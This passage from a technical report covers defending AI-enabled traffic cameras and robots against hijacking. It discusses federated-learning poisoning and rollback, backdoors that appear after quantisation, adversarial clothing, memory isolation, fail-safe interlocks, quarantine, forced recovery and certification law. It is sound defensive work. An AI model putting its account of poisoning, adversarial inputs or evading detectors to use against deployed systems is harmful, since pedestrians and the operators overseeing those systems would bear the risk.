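| Two machines run the same part | Any difference between them | Twice the computation for that part |
| Random repeats of 1% of inferences | Tampering that continues for some time | 1% more computation |
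| Zero-knowledge proof of the inference | A wrong output, even if the checker can't see the data | Much more computation on the machine that makes the proof |

These overhead figures are calculated rather than measured on a camera. Random repeats take little computation but are unsuitable for the crossing, because they have a 95% chance of catching a computer that alters 300 results but only a 1% chance of catching one that alters a single result. Two machines from the same supplier may also share a flaw, which an attacker could use to make both give the same wrong answer.

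Freivalds' check lets the camera detect false results from the cabinet. But if the camera is compromised, it can send the cabinet false intermediate results, and the final answer can be wrong even if the cabinet processes them correctly. Detecting this requires a proof of execution from the camera. The crossing network is 4 MB, small enough to fit on one device, and running all of it there avoids both problems.

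### Which cameras may contribute

If the city wants its cameras to learn together, the server should accept updates only from cameras with registered keys that have recently passed attestation. A new or repaired camera could wait a few weeks before contributing, so that staff can first compare its behaviour with that of neighbouring cameras. These checks don't exclude a genuine camera with unmodified software if somebody has shown it misleading scenes, so the server still needs an aggregation rule.

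Each camera should have equal weight, or a weight based on its number of images up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 1,000 images, the camera that reported a million would drop from 91% of the total weight in the round to 1%. The server can then clip the updates. Nijsse and colleagues also list FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small trusted set of images and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction. Mouri and colleagues agree that such a set helps, but object that federated learning is supposed to keep client data off the server. The city could avoid this problem by staging its own photographs. These would have to include wheelchairs and bad weather so that the server didn't reduce the weight of uncompromised cameras that had learned from such scenes.

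The combined model should go through the same testing, signing and staged release as any other model. If the cameras installed each round's result automatically, one bad result could reach the whole fleet before anyone looked at it.

Removing a poisoned update from a model is harder than rejecting it when it arrives. If staff discover in round 500 that camera 17 has been sending poisoned updates since round 200, the reliable method is to return to the model saved after round 199 and repeat the later rounds without that camera. Subtracting its updates isn't enough, because the other cameras trained on a model that those updates had changed. Saving the model after each of 500 rounds takes 8 GB at 16 MB per copy. Saving all 100 updates from each round takes another 800 GB, but lets staff look for other cameras that behaved like camera 17.

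FedRecover tries to avoid most of the retraining by using saved information from earlier rounds. Chen and colleagues cite tests in which it worked well on simple, balanced image sets but poorly on more varied ones, so street images may be too difficult for it. The city could also exclude camera 17 and wait for further training to repair the shared model, but the crossings would depend on a damaged model for an unknown time. The cameras should instead go back to the last version before round 200 while the server retrains.

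Secure aggregation makes a hijacked camera harder to identify, because the server has only the sums of the cameras' updates. The server can still record which cameras took part in each round and check which ones the bad rounds have in common. If the city can't maintain these records and tests, it should collect a limited set of street images with faces blurred and have the maker train the network centrally. This gives up some privacy, but it prevents a hijacked camera from submitting an update to the shared model.

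## Containing a break-in and restoring the device

Some attacks will succeed despite these defences. The operator can prepare by limiting how much of the device one flaw exposes, limiting what the device can physically do, and having a way to restore it that the attacker can't block.

### Dividing the camera into compartments

*Enabling Security on the Edge* (2025) reports that drones and similar devices often run their network software, drivers and motor control with no isolation between them, so a flaw in one part can compromise the rest. An attacker who sends a malformed network message to a crossing camera built this way could gain control of the camera's requests to the traffic light.

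Compartments are parts of the software that can't read or change each other's memory. Under the principle of least privilege, each one gets only the access it needs. The crossing camera could have four compartments.

| Compartment | What it can use | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|
| Network software | The network link and encrypted messages | Delayed or missing reports and updates |
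| Update installer | The spare software slot | Files that secure boot then rejects |
| Image processing and model | The sensor and a read-only copy of the weights | False detections, and the footage |
| Light requests | The detections and the output to the traffic controller | False or missing requests |

An attacker who breaks into the network software then needs a second flaw, in the narrow connection between two compartments, to affect the light.

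Many of the flaws that compartments have to contain are memory errors. If a program written in C reserves 64 bytes for a camera's name and then copies in 100, the last 36 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may be the address of the code to run afterwards. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most such errors. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) gives the example of Android, where memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities to 24% in six years. A share can fall without the count falling, but this drop is large enough to suggest a real improvement.

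However, rewriting old software is expensive, and a safe language doesn't confine malicious code from a supplier. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Rust's compiler has known bugs that hostile code can exploit, and that it doesn't guarantee security against such code.

### Pointers with built-in limits

CHERI is a processor design that enforces memory limits in hardware. In an ordinary program, a pointer is a number giving a location in memory. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which also records where the permitted area starts and ends and what the program may do there. If a capability covers 64 bytes, the processor blocks a write to the 65th. A hidden tag bit marks each genuine capability, and overwriting any part of one clears the tag, so an attacker can't forge a capability by writing numbers into memory.

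CHERIoT adapts this design to microcontrollers. Amar and colleagues built an operating system for it whose most critical part, the code that switches between compartments, has 355 instructions. After startup, no component, including those of the operating system, can access all of the device's memory. Each extra compartment takes 83 bytes, and calling one takes 209 processor cycles on average, compared with 6 for an ordinary function. If a camera made 40 such calls per frame at 10 frames per second, they would use about 0.25% of the researchers' 33 MHz test processor. The processor's own overhead was larger, at about 21% on a standard speed test.

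Existing C code needs little rewriting. A network library of about 25,000 lines ran without changes to its own code, though isolating it properly took another 1,700 lines. The researchers crashed this library with a malformed packet while a small internet-connected application was running. The system restarted only the affected compartment, in 0.27 seconds, and the application reconnected to its server 12 seconds later. An attacker could keep such a device offline by sending about five of these packets a minute, and Amar and colleagues acknowledge that restarting can't prevent this. But a crossing camera with separate compartments could keep detecting pedestrians and requesting time while offline.

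The design also helps a buyer check suppliers' code. When the maker builds the firmware, a tool lists which compartments can call which others, and the buyer can test that list against rules such as "only one compartment may use the network", without seeing all the source code. In 2024 somebody hid a backdoor in liblzma, a compression library that some Linux systems used in their remote-login software. A new request for network access from a compression library would appear on the list, but a backdoor that misuses only the access its compartment already has would not.

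CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from the threats it is meant to stop. Schreyer tested four kinds of memory attack in an emulator, a program that imitates the chip, and all of them succeeded with one or two precisely placed faults. A real attacker can't place faults so exactly and may need more of them. None of the four attacks worked without a fault, so CHERI still makes an attacker's job harder.

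CHERIoT products are only beginning to reach customers. The CHERIoT project (2025) declared its instruction set stable and said that SCI Semiconductor planned mass production for 2026. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by an SCI co-founder, reported that the company had its first ICENI chips on development boards by March. In September, Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reported orders worth over £2 million and new funding to increase production. Three researchers who are among the main active contributors to the CHERIoT operating system work at SCI, so a buyer should look for independent measurements.

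For larger processors, the specification that adds CHERI to RISC-V, an open processor standard, was still a draft in May 2026 (LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026)). Codasip, which licenses processor designs, announced in April that it would sell its low-end business to concentrate on CHERI (Cox, *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*, 2026). CHERI is still moving "from research to commercial readiness", as the British research funder UKRI (2026) put it when offering £7.7 million for a centre to help with that move.

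CHERIoT targets devices with tens or hundreds of kilobytes of memory, so it could suit a pump sensor now. The crossing camera's 4 MB neural network needs a chip with more memory, but a CHERIoT chip beside it could handle the requests to the light.

### An attack on a helicopter in flight

On a processor with conventional memory protection, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, can isolate compartments. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that its 10,000 lines of C code behave as specified. Further proofs show that a program can't change data unless the system's access rules allow it.

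DARPA, the US military research agency, tested seL4 on aircraft in its HACMS programme. One of them was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a team of professional attackers broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which handles the radio and camera and sends commands to a separate flight computer. They first ran the existing software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into isolated parts. They rewrote the radio, encryption and mission software in a safer language and left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine.

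In February 2017, the attackers tried again during a flight with two test pilots on board, according to DARPA (2025). They had all the code and documentation, access to all outside communication, and full control of the camera's virtual machine. They also had a virus on a USB stick that somebody had inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't break out of the camera's virtual machine or affect flight safety.

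The result is strong evidence for isolation because the attackers started with a successful break-in. But it comes from one team's test of one design, and the camera could still send false data. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera could lock onto a point on the ground and guide the helicopter into an orbit above it. The mission software checked the camera's data, but a plausible false position might pass such a check and make the helicopter circle the wrong place.

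The proofs also had gaps. They didn't cover information leaks through timing, and they depended on the hardware working correctly. The team proved that a model of the start-up program set the access rules correctly, but hadn't proved this for the actual code. Their argument that the kernel's properties made the whole aircraft secure was informal. They also excluded radio jamming and assumed that the encryption was sound. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack on drones that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring used alone.

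A crossing camera could use the same layout, running its image software in a Linux virtual machine and handling light requests in a small separate program. An attacker who took over the virtual machine could still falsely report an empty crossing, so the city also needs protection outside the camera.

### Limiting what the camera can do to the light

The connection from the camera to the traffic controller should carry only one message, a request for more crossing time. An electrical contact that is either open or closed is enough for this, and it can't carry malware. The controller accepts the request only while pedestrians have priority, and adds at most eight seconds. The camera can't shorten the pedestrian phase or give cars a green light, so a false request can only keep cars waiting.

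A hijacked camera can also fail to request extra crossing time, so the normal timing has to be safe without that request. At the 12-metre crossing described earlier, 17 seconds is enough for someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second. Adding eight seconds gives enough time to someone who walks at 0.52 metres a second. Anyone slower than 0.8 metres a second still depends on the camera, unless the crossing also has a button that requests the full 25 seconds.

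An interlock is a mechanism that prevents a dangerous combination of outputs. Many traffic signal cabinets contain one, called a conflict monitor in North America. It measures the power going to the lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting directions have green at once. It works even if the controller is faulty or hacked. But it doesn't detect people, so it won't stop cars from getting a green light while a slow pedestrian is still crossing. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests similar safeguards for industrial equipment, such as spring-loaded valves that return to a safe position.

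### A simple controller that takes over

Moving robots need more than a fixed timer. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the system, and a small program switches to a simple, well-tested controller before the system reaches a state it can't recover from.

For a delivery robot, the simple controller might only brake. If the robot moves at speed v, brakes at rate a and needs up to T seconds to notice an obstacle and start braking, it has to switch when the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

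d ≤ vT + v²/(2a).

At 2 metres a second, with a = 2 metres per second squared and T = 0.3 seconds, the limit is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 metres. The robot brakes at 1.6 metres whatever route the neural network plans, even if the network has been hacked, has received deceptive inputs or is wrong.

This works only if the complex controller can't alter the simple one, the switching program or the distance sensor. These three parts should therefore run on a separate chip or in a protected compartment. An attacker who makes the distance sensor give false readings can still defeat the system or make the robot stop repeatedly. Stopping is also not safe everywhere. A helicopter's simple controller has to keep it flying, and a robot halfway across a road may need to reach the kerb first.

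People also need a way to intervene. The Canadian guidance says off switches and overrides should work without the AI's cooperation and operators should test them regularly. At the crossing, a locked switch in the roadside cabinet could disconnect the camera from the controller. A remote override is faster when thousands of cameras are affected, but it needs its own login and permissions because an intruder could also use it.

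### Separating networks and quarantining cameras

Network segmentation divides a network into sections and blocks traffic between them unless a rule allows it. The cabinet's router could let each camera contact only the update server, the reporting service and the attestation verifier. A worm on one camera then couldn't attack the others directly, although it might still spread through a shared server. The Canadian guidance also recommends separating AI systems from the networks that control physical equipment.

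Quarantine applies stricter rules to a suspect device. The router has to enforce them, since malware on the camera can ignore an instruction to disconnect. The camera should still be able to reach the verifier and the update server, or staff will have to repair it in person. The traffic controller should ignore the camera's requests during quarantine.

The Canadian guidance suggests that small organisations quarantine a device automatically when it triggers one of their basic alarm rules. That is reasonable for an office printer but risky for a safety device. At the 1% daily false-alarm rate discussed earlier, the city would quarantine 100 healthy cameras a day. If staff took four hours to clear each one, about 17 would be out of service at any time.

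If the city had kept the crossing at 12 seconds and relied on the camera to add more, someone who took two seconds to start and then walked at 0.8 metres a second would still be 4 metres from the far kerb when the time ran out. So the controller should switch to at least 17 seconds whenever its camera is in quarantine. This adds five seconds to a 90-second cycle, which drivers can tolerate.

An attacker could also trigger alarms on purpose to get the whole fleet quarantined. If the crossings have safe fixed timing to fall back on, automatic quarantine can continue, because losing the cameras is mostly an inconvenience. If they don't, the system should stop after perhaps 50 cameras and wait for a person to decide whether to continue. That limit also gives a real intruder more time, which is another reason to set up the fixed timing first.

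### Putting the camera back into service

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) divide the defence of firmware into protection, detection and recovery. Protection allows only authorised updates to change firmware and critical settings. Detection identifies any other change. Recovery restores the firmware and settings from a copy that the attacker couldn't alter. Each function needs a root of trust. NIST wrote the guidelines mainly for computers and servers, but the scheme also suits a camera.

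The spare software slot is not a safe recovery copy, because an intruder who controls the running system can write to it just as updates do. The maker should store a small recovery program in memory that the main software can't change. It needs to do little more than contact the update server, check signatures and install the latest release. A full copy of the original software would be less useful, since after five years it would probably contain known flaws.

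Recovery then has six steps, and their order matters:

1. Isolate the camera. The traffic controller starts ignoring it and the router puts it in quarantine, but staff leave the power on.
2. Preserve evidence. Some malware exists only in working memory and disappears at a restart. Staff should save the router and server logs and, if the root of trust can make one, a copy of the camera's memory. Malware can falsify a copy that ordinary software makes.
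3. Revoke the camera's keys and any passwords it stored. If staff did this after reloading the software, an intruder could use the stolen keys in the meantime.
4. Reload the firmware, model, labels and settings, using a release that fixes the original flaw. Reinstalling the vulnerable version invites the attacker back.
5. Attest the camera with a new challenge and give it new keys.
6. Readmit it in stages. For a day or two it can report what it detects without affecting the light, while staff compare it with nearby cameras.

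The third and fifth steps are easier on a chip that uses a scheme called DICE. The chip derives the camera's key from a permanent secret and the hash of its early start-up code. If the fixed release changes that code, the camera gets a new key that the malware never had. This protection fails if the attacker has extracted the permanent secret, in which case staff should replace the processor.

If 2,000 of a city's cameras are compromised, nobody can examine them all. It makes sense to keep the logs for every camera but remove only five or ten cameras for a full investigation. Copies of a camera's memory may contain street images, so the city should decide in advance who can see the copies and when to delete them.

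### When the camera refuses to be repaired

Sending a 20 MB release to all 10,000 cameras over a one-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes, but malware that controls a camera can prevent it from installing the update. Sending technicians takes much longer. Ten crews that each repair eight cameras a day would need 125 working days for the fleet.

*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) proposes CIDER, a system that lets an operator force a hijacked device to restart and install firmware. Many chips have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the device if the software stops resetting it. Malware can reset an ordinary watchdog, but in CIDER only a fresh signed ticket from the operator's server can postpone the restart. When the server stops sending tickets to a hijacked camera, the timer runs out and the camera restarts. A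 small protected program runs before anything else and installs the firmware specified by the server. The researchers built versions for three common kinds of device board.

Lazarus, a follow-up system from 2020, does this on a microcontroller with TrustZone. It also restricts access to flash memory to stop malware from destroying the chip by wearing out the flash with repeated writes.

The lifetime of a ticket determines how long an intruder can keep control of a camera. With one-hour tickets, the city regains control about an hour after it decides to act, but a three-hour network failure would restart every healthy camera. Day-long tickets avoid most of these restarts but give the intruder up to a day. One hour seems better for crossings with safe fixed timing, provided that a healthy camera can restart its current software without the server. The ticket server also becomes a target, because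 an attacker who shuts it down can restart the whole fleet.

### Long absences, closed companies and stolen keys

A camera that spends eight months in a warehouse misses every update released during that time. When it reconnects, the network should treat it as suspect and let it reach only the servers it needs for recovery. Its certificates may have expired, and its clock may be wrong. If the maker has replaced its signing keys twice in the meantime, the camera may not accept the newest ones directly. The Update Framework handles this by having each set of root keys sign the next, so the server has to keep every intermediate file, even those that almost no device still needs.

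If the maker has gone out of business, nobody can sign a fix. The city could beforehand require the maker to deposit its source code and build tools with a third party, and to let the cameras accept a second signing key that the city holds offline. Thieves could then steal that key too, and the city has to pay someone to write the fixes. If an existing fleet has no such arrangement, disconnecting the cameras from the network may be enough for a while. They can still detect people and close the contact to the traffic controller, but the city loses their reports and can't check them remotely.

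An attacker who steals the maker's update key could sign malware whose version number is high enough to use up the camera's one-time version counter. The camera would then reject all later releases. The maker can reduce this risk by having the protected start-up program raise the counter by only one step per release.

As soon as the city suspects that a key has been stolen, it should block updates at the routers. If the maker kept separate root keys offline, it can use them to replace the stolen key. The recovery program should also rely on those root keys, because otherwise the attacker can sign a false recovery. Attestation helps find affected cameras if the list of genuine releases is stored where the thief can't change it. If the stolen key is the only one whose hash is in a chip's permanent memory, the camera needs a new processor.

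### Clean-up by the authorities

Many owners never learn that their devices are infected, and police sometimes act without waiting for them. In January 2024, the U.S. Justice Department announced that the FBI had used a court order to delete malware from hundreds of American home and office routers. The department said Chinese state hackers were using the routers to hide their activity. Most were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The FBI also blocked the routers from contacting the botnet, but restarting a router removed that block and left the router open to infection again.

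The main argument for such operations is that hijacked devices harm people other than their owners. The owner of a hijacked television box may notice nothing while it helps to flood a hospital's website with traffic. Writing to two million owners takes months, many would ignore the letter, and some devices have no maker left to fix them. Police who have taken over a botnet's command server may be able to remove the malware in a day. A court can limit the operation to deleting particular files and forbid the police from reading anything else.

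Opponents of police removing malware from people's devices object that the state is entering private property without permission, even if for a good purpose, and that each operation makes a broader one easier to justify. A court in one country can't authorise changes to devices in another. Deleting the malware may destroy evidence the owner needs. The police also can't test every combination of device and software, and somebody has to pay if a command disables a machine. Since the original flaw usually remains, a cleaned device may be infected again the next day.

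Much of the disagreement depends on what the device does. For a router or a television box, deleting known malware under a narrow court order seems justified, if the police have tested the command on the same model and tell the owners afterwards. Changing passwords or installing new firmware is harder to justify because it can lock owners out or break something they rely on.

A device that controls physical equipment needs more caution. Police working remotely may see only an internet address and not know that the device operates a traffic light, which a restart could interrupt at a bad moment. They should contact the operator first and act alone only if the device is causing serious harm and nobody responds. The city can reduce the chance that police have to act alone by giving the national incident response centre a telephone number that somebody answers at night.

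## Testing a device and meeting legal requirements

Before buying 10,000 crossing cameras, the city needs to know whether they withstand the attacks their maker claims they can, and whether the maker may legally sell them. A camera can meet every legal requirement and still fail to detect a pedestrian in adversarial clothes, so checking legal compliance can't replace testing.

### Six steps and their pass marks

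| Step | What the assessor does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claims and attackers | Writes each claim as "this attacker, with this access, can't cause this result" | Every claim has a result that would disprove it, and both sides have signed the list of excluded attacks |
| 2. Test the shipped build | Buys cameras through the normal sales channel | Hashes of the firmware, eight-bit model, labels and settings match the release on sale |
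| 3. Attempt each route | Tries the network, cloud service, update service, ports, stored files and sensor | Each attempt fails or does no more harm than the claim allows, and the report marks untried routes "untested" |
| 4. Attack with knowledge of the defences | Gives the attackers the full design and time to adapt | The claim still holds |
| 5. Measure false alarms | Runs the detectors on healthy cameras in normal service | The upper confidence limit is below the claimed rate |
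| 6. Rehearse recovery | Puts a harmless test program on a camera and asks the city's own staff to restore it | The program is gone, the server refuses the old keys, the light stayed safe and staff met the deadline |

No test result could disprove a claim such as "bank-grade security", so the maker should rewrite it or drop it.

The third step needs written permission. The city can authorise attacks only on what it owns. If the cloud service runs on another company's computers, the assessor needs that company's consent too. The team should use test accounts and a traffic controller on a bench, and one named person should be able to stop the work at any time. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends including spoofed sensor data and malicious configuration changes in such tests.

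For the fourth step, Tekeste and colleagues recommend strong attacks adapted to the defence, equal budgets for every system under comparison, and a stated limit on queries and computing power. They also warn about gradient masking, which affects attacks that find a harmful input by calculating how the network's errors change as each pixel changes. A defence can hide that information without making the network harder to fool, so a different search may still succeed. The assessor should therefore run the same attack on an undefended copy of the network. If it fails there too, the attack is too weak to test the defence.

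### Three claims about the camera

The results in this example are invented.

| Claim | Attacker | Test and pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login for one camera can't read or control another | Remote, with camera 17's genuine key | 40 kinds of request aimed at camera 18, all refused | The server accepts one, an old restart command: fail |
| The camera misses fewer than 10% of walkers in adversarial clothes | Owns the same camera and knows its defences | 61 walks in clothes designed against the shipped model, with at most two misses | Nine misses: fail |
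| Altered weights raise an alarm within 20 seconds, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% per camera per day | Can write to working memory | 100 alterations, all caught in time, and an upper limit on false alarms below 0.1% | All caught, but two false alarms in 3,000 camera-days: rate not shown |

An attacker needs only one request that works, so refusing 39 of 40 is not enough. The maker can correct the server the same day, and the assessor should then repeat all 40 requests in case the correction broke another check.

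The clothing test allows at most two misses in 61 walks because a camera that really missed 10% of walkers would do that well slightly less than 5% of the time. A test of 29 walks with no misses gives similar confidence. The assessor has to choose the number of walks beforehand, or the maker could ask to stop when the results look good. The walks should also vary in person, weather and direction, because 61 walks by one person on one afternoon are close to a single trial.

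After this failure, the maker should withdraw the claim, but the city may still be able to use the camera. The assessor can instead test whether the traffic controller always gives slow walkers their 17 seconds, even when the camera reports nobody.

The third claim is hard to test because a properly locked camera won't let the assessor change its memory. The maker has to supply a unit with debugging switched on, and the assessor has to confirm that everything else on it matches the shipped build. The two false alarms in 3,000 camera-days give an average rate of 0.07%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.21% at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.1% with two false alarms would take a trial of about 6,300 camera-days, or 63 days on 100 cameras.

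### How an assessment can mislead

Cameras run a quantised version of the network, so a test report on the 32-bit version would miss backdoors that appear only after quantisation. Testing a single device can be just as misleading. A laboratory could have attacked one DJI vacuum for months without noticing that its owner's token also gave access to thousands of others.

A report that gives a detection rate without a false-alarm rate is nearly useless, because a detector that raises an alarm on every frame has a 100% detection rate.

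Buyers should also check whether the test excluded any attacks they are worried about. A result of "no critical findings" may mean only that nobody opened the device's case or tested its cloud service.

### The rules in late 2026

| Rule | Applies from | Main duties | Largest fine | Does it cover the crossing camera? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting: 11 September 2026. Other product duties: 11 December 2027 | Secure design, updates, reports of attacks | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
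| EU radio equipment rules | 1 August 2025 | Protection of networks, personal data and payments | Each country decides | If it has a radio |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Probably |
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | Passwords, a contact for reports, a stated support period | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | No, unless it is also a consumer product |
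| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary | Testing in return for a label | None for staying out | No |

For the fines with two figures, the higher one is normally the limit.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers most products that connect to a network, and any cloud service from the maker that the product needs to work. Cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own rules. The maker must assess the risks, ship the product without known exploitable flaws, and fix new ones throughout a support period that is normally at least five years.

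Makers can assess most products themselves, but stricter procedures apply to those the CRA lists as important or critical. Home security cameras are listed as important, but a camera sold only for traffic signals seems to fall outside that list. Including a listed component, such as a security chip, doesn't by itself change the camera's category. The CRA also requires EU countries to ensure that public buyers take its requirements into account, which gives the city a legal basis for asking about them.

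### Reporting an attack within a day

The maker, not the city, has the duty to report. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page, a maker has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its camera, and a full notification within 72 hours of learning of it. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident. Makers submit reports through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duty began on schedule.

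A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. A researcher's private report of a new weakness therefore doesn't trigger the reporting deadline, but from December 2027 the main duties still require the maker to deal with it.

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that most of the CRA covers a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if the maker substantially modifies it later, but the reporting duty applies whatever the date of sale and continues after support ends. The attack on French supermarkets came a month after the duty began, so the maker of a refrigeration controller would have to report a flaw that attackers had exploited in it, however old the controller was. However, a weak password chosen by the owner may not count as a flaw in the product.

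The article on fines, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, applies only from 11 December 2027. For the 15 months before that, makers must report but don't yet face the CRA's own fines. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) fixed a drafting error in the exemptions, which now cover the largest fines. For instance, small companies that miss the 24-hour deadline don't have to pay them.

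The reporting procedure may change again. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposed single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. The Council of the EU (2026) was still discussing the proposal in June.

### Radio equipment

EU radio rules have included cybersecurity requirements since August 2025. They apply to cameras that use Wi-Fi or a mobile network, but not to those connected only by cable. The matching standard, EN 18031, has separate parts on preventing harm to networks, protecting personal data, and preventing financial fraud. Makers work through its decision trees to determine, for example, whether a product needs access control and whether its updates are secure.

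A maker that follows the EN 18031 standard can normally assess its own product, but the Commission made exceptions when it recognised the standard in January 2025. For example, if users can choose to have no password, the maker has to involve an independent body. The CRA largely overlaps with these requirements, and the EU intends it to replace them.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and, where relevant, guard against poisoned training data, altered models and adversarial inputs. These duties were due to apply in August 2026 to uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August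 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

Annex III includes safety components in the management of road traffic, as Addleshaw Goddard notes. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people. A camera that gives slow walkers more time seems to meet the first test at any crossing, and the second at crossings where the fixed timing is too short for them. A maker can't avoid the second test by advertising the camera as a way to improve traffic flow. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples, which the maker should check before relying on this reading.

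If the maker sells one camera of a given model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The city should write that date into its contract, or it may own 10,000 cameras whose maker has no plan to make them comply.

Delivery robots will probably have to meet AI requirements under the machinery rules instead. The amendments exempt machinery from most of the AI Act, and the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

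### Britain's three duties and America's unfinished label

The UK's requirements are minimal, but they already apply. Makers of connected consumer products can't use a universal default password, and they must publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. A doorbell camera could meet these requirements even if the AI model inside it were deceptive or backdoored. A 2025 amendment exempted motor vehicles.

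The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for consumer wireless devices, overseen by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Neenan (2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 over its lead administrator's ties to China, and that the administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, stepped down that December. The FCC chose the ioXt Alliance as the replacement on 13 April 2026 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). The agency still had to finalise how the programme would work at that point, so a missing label is not evidence against a product.

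### What the standards ask about the model

| Document | Subject | What it asks about the model |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Consumer connected devices | Nothing specific, though its advice on software integrity can cover a model file |
| EN 18031 | Radio equipment | Nothing specific |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI systems | Records of models and data, hashes for shared model files, security tests before release, monitoring and safe disposal |
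| NIST IR 8259A and IR 8425 | Connected devices | Nothing specific |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks on AI | No requirements, but a catalogue of attacks and defences with their known limits |

The device standard from ETSI, a European standards body, recommends secure boot but does not require it. Under the standard, makers must also check incoming data for errors, but a photograph of someone wearing adversarial clothes is valid data and would pass.

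ETSI's AI standard, which began as a technical specification in 2025, is much more useful for questions about the model. It requires developers to test for security but doesn't specify how many attacks a model has to withstand. An assessor can use it to decide which documents to request, then choose attacks from the NIST catalogue. The catalogue doesn't set pass marks either, so the assessor and the city have to agree on them.

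### Where device rules and AI rules meet

A high-risk camera that meets the CRA can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The CRA already allowed this, and the 2026 amendments repeat it in the AI Act. The maker can use the same evidence on signed updates, separate keys and access control for both laws. But the CRA declaration has to show the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so a declaration that doesn't cover altered models or adversarial inputs looks incomplete. The maker must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

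Neither law sets a pass mark for resisting adversarial clothes or a minimum length for a backdoor search. Independent testers may never try either attack, because the AI Act currently requires independent bodies only for biometric systems among its Annex III uses, and the CRA allows self-assessment for most products. The camera's legal file also won't show whether the city set the crossing's fixed timing long enough, since that depends on how the city installed it.

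### Whether certification works

Certification saves buyers from repeating the same tests. If 50 cities each spent €40,000 on testing the same camera model, they would spend €2 million in total on nearly identical reports. Certification also protects careful makers from cheaper competitors that leave security out, because buyers can't otherwise see the difference. The case is strongest for mandatory minimum rules, because weak passwords and exposed services caused many of the known takeovers.

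Critics argue that certification rewards the makers who write the best documents. The maker often pays the laboratory and proposes the scope of the evaluation, and the certificate covers a version that the next update will replace. Tekeste and colleagues also say that regulations and standards give no direct technical assurance of robustness, although they can require organisations to check for it.

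Experience with other kinds of certification supports both sides. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) found that websites with the best-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The seal involved little real checking, so it attracted companies that needed to look honest. Strict testing can also miss flaws. In 2024 the security company NinjaLab found a side-channel flaw in Infineon security chips that about 80 top-level evaluations had missed over 14 years.

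The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security controls, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful organisations are more likely to apply for the certificate, however, so it may account for only part of the difference. None of this evidence concerns AI devices, and there seems to be no good study comparing break-ins on labelled and unlabelled ones.

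The city should require proof of compliance from every bidder, because it is easy to request and rules out the worst products. It should then spend its own test budget on what the paperwork is least likely to cover: access between cameras in the cloud service, clothing designed to fool the cameras at a real crossing, and a full rehearsal of recovery.
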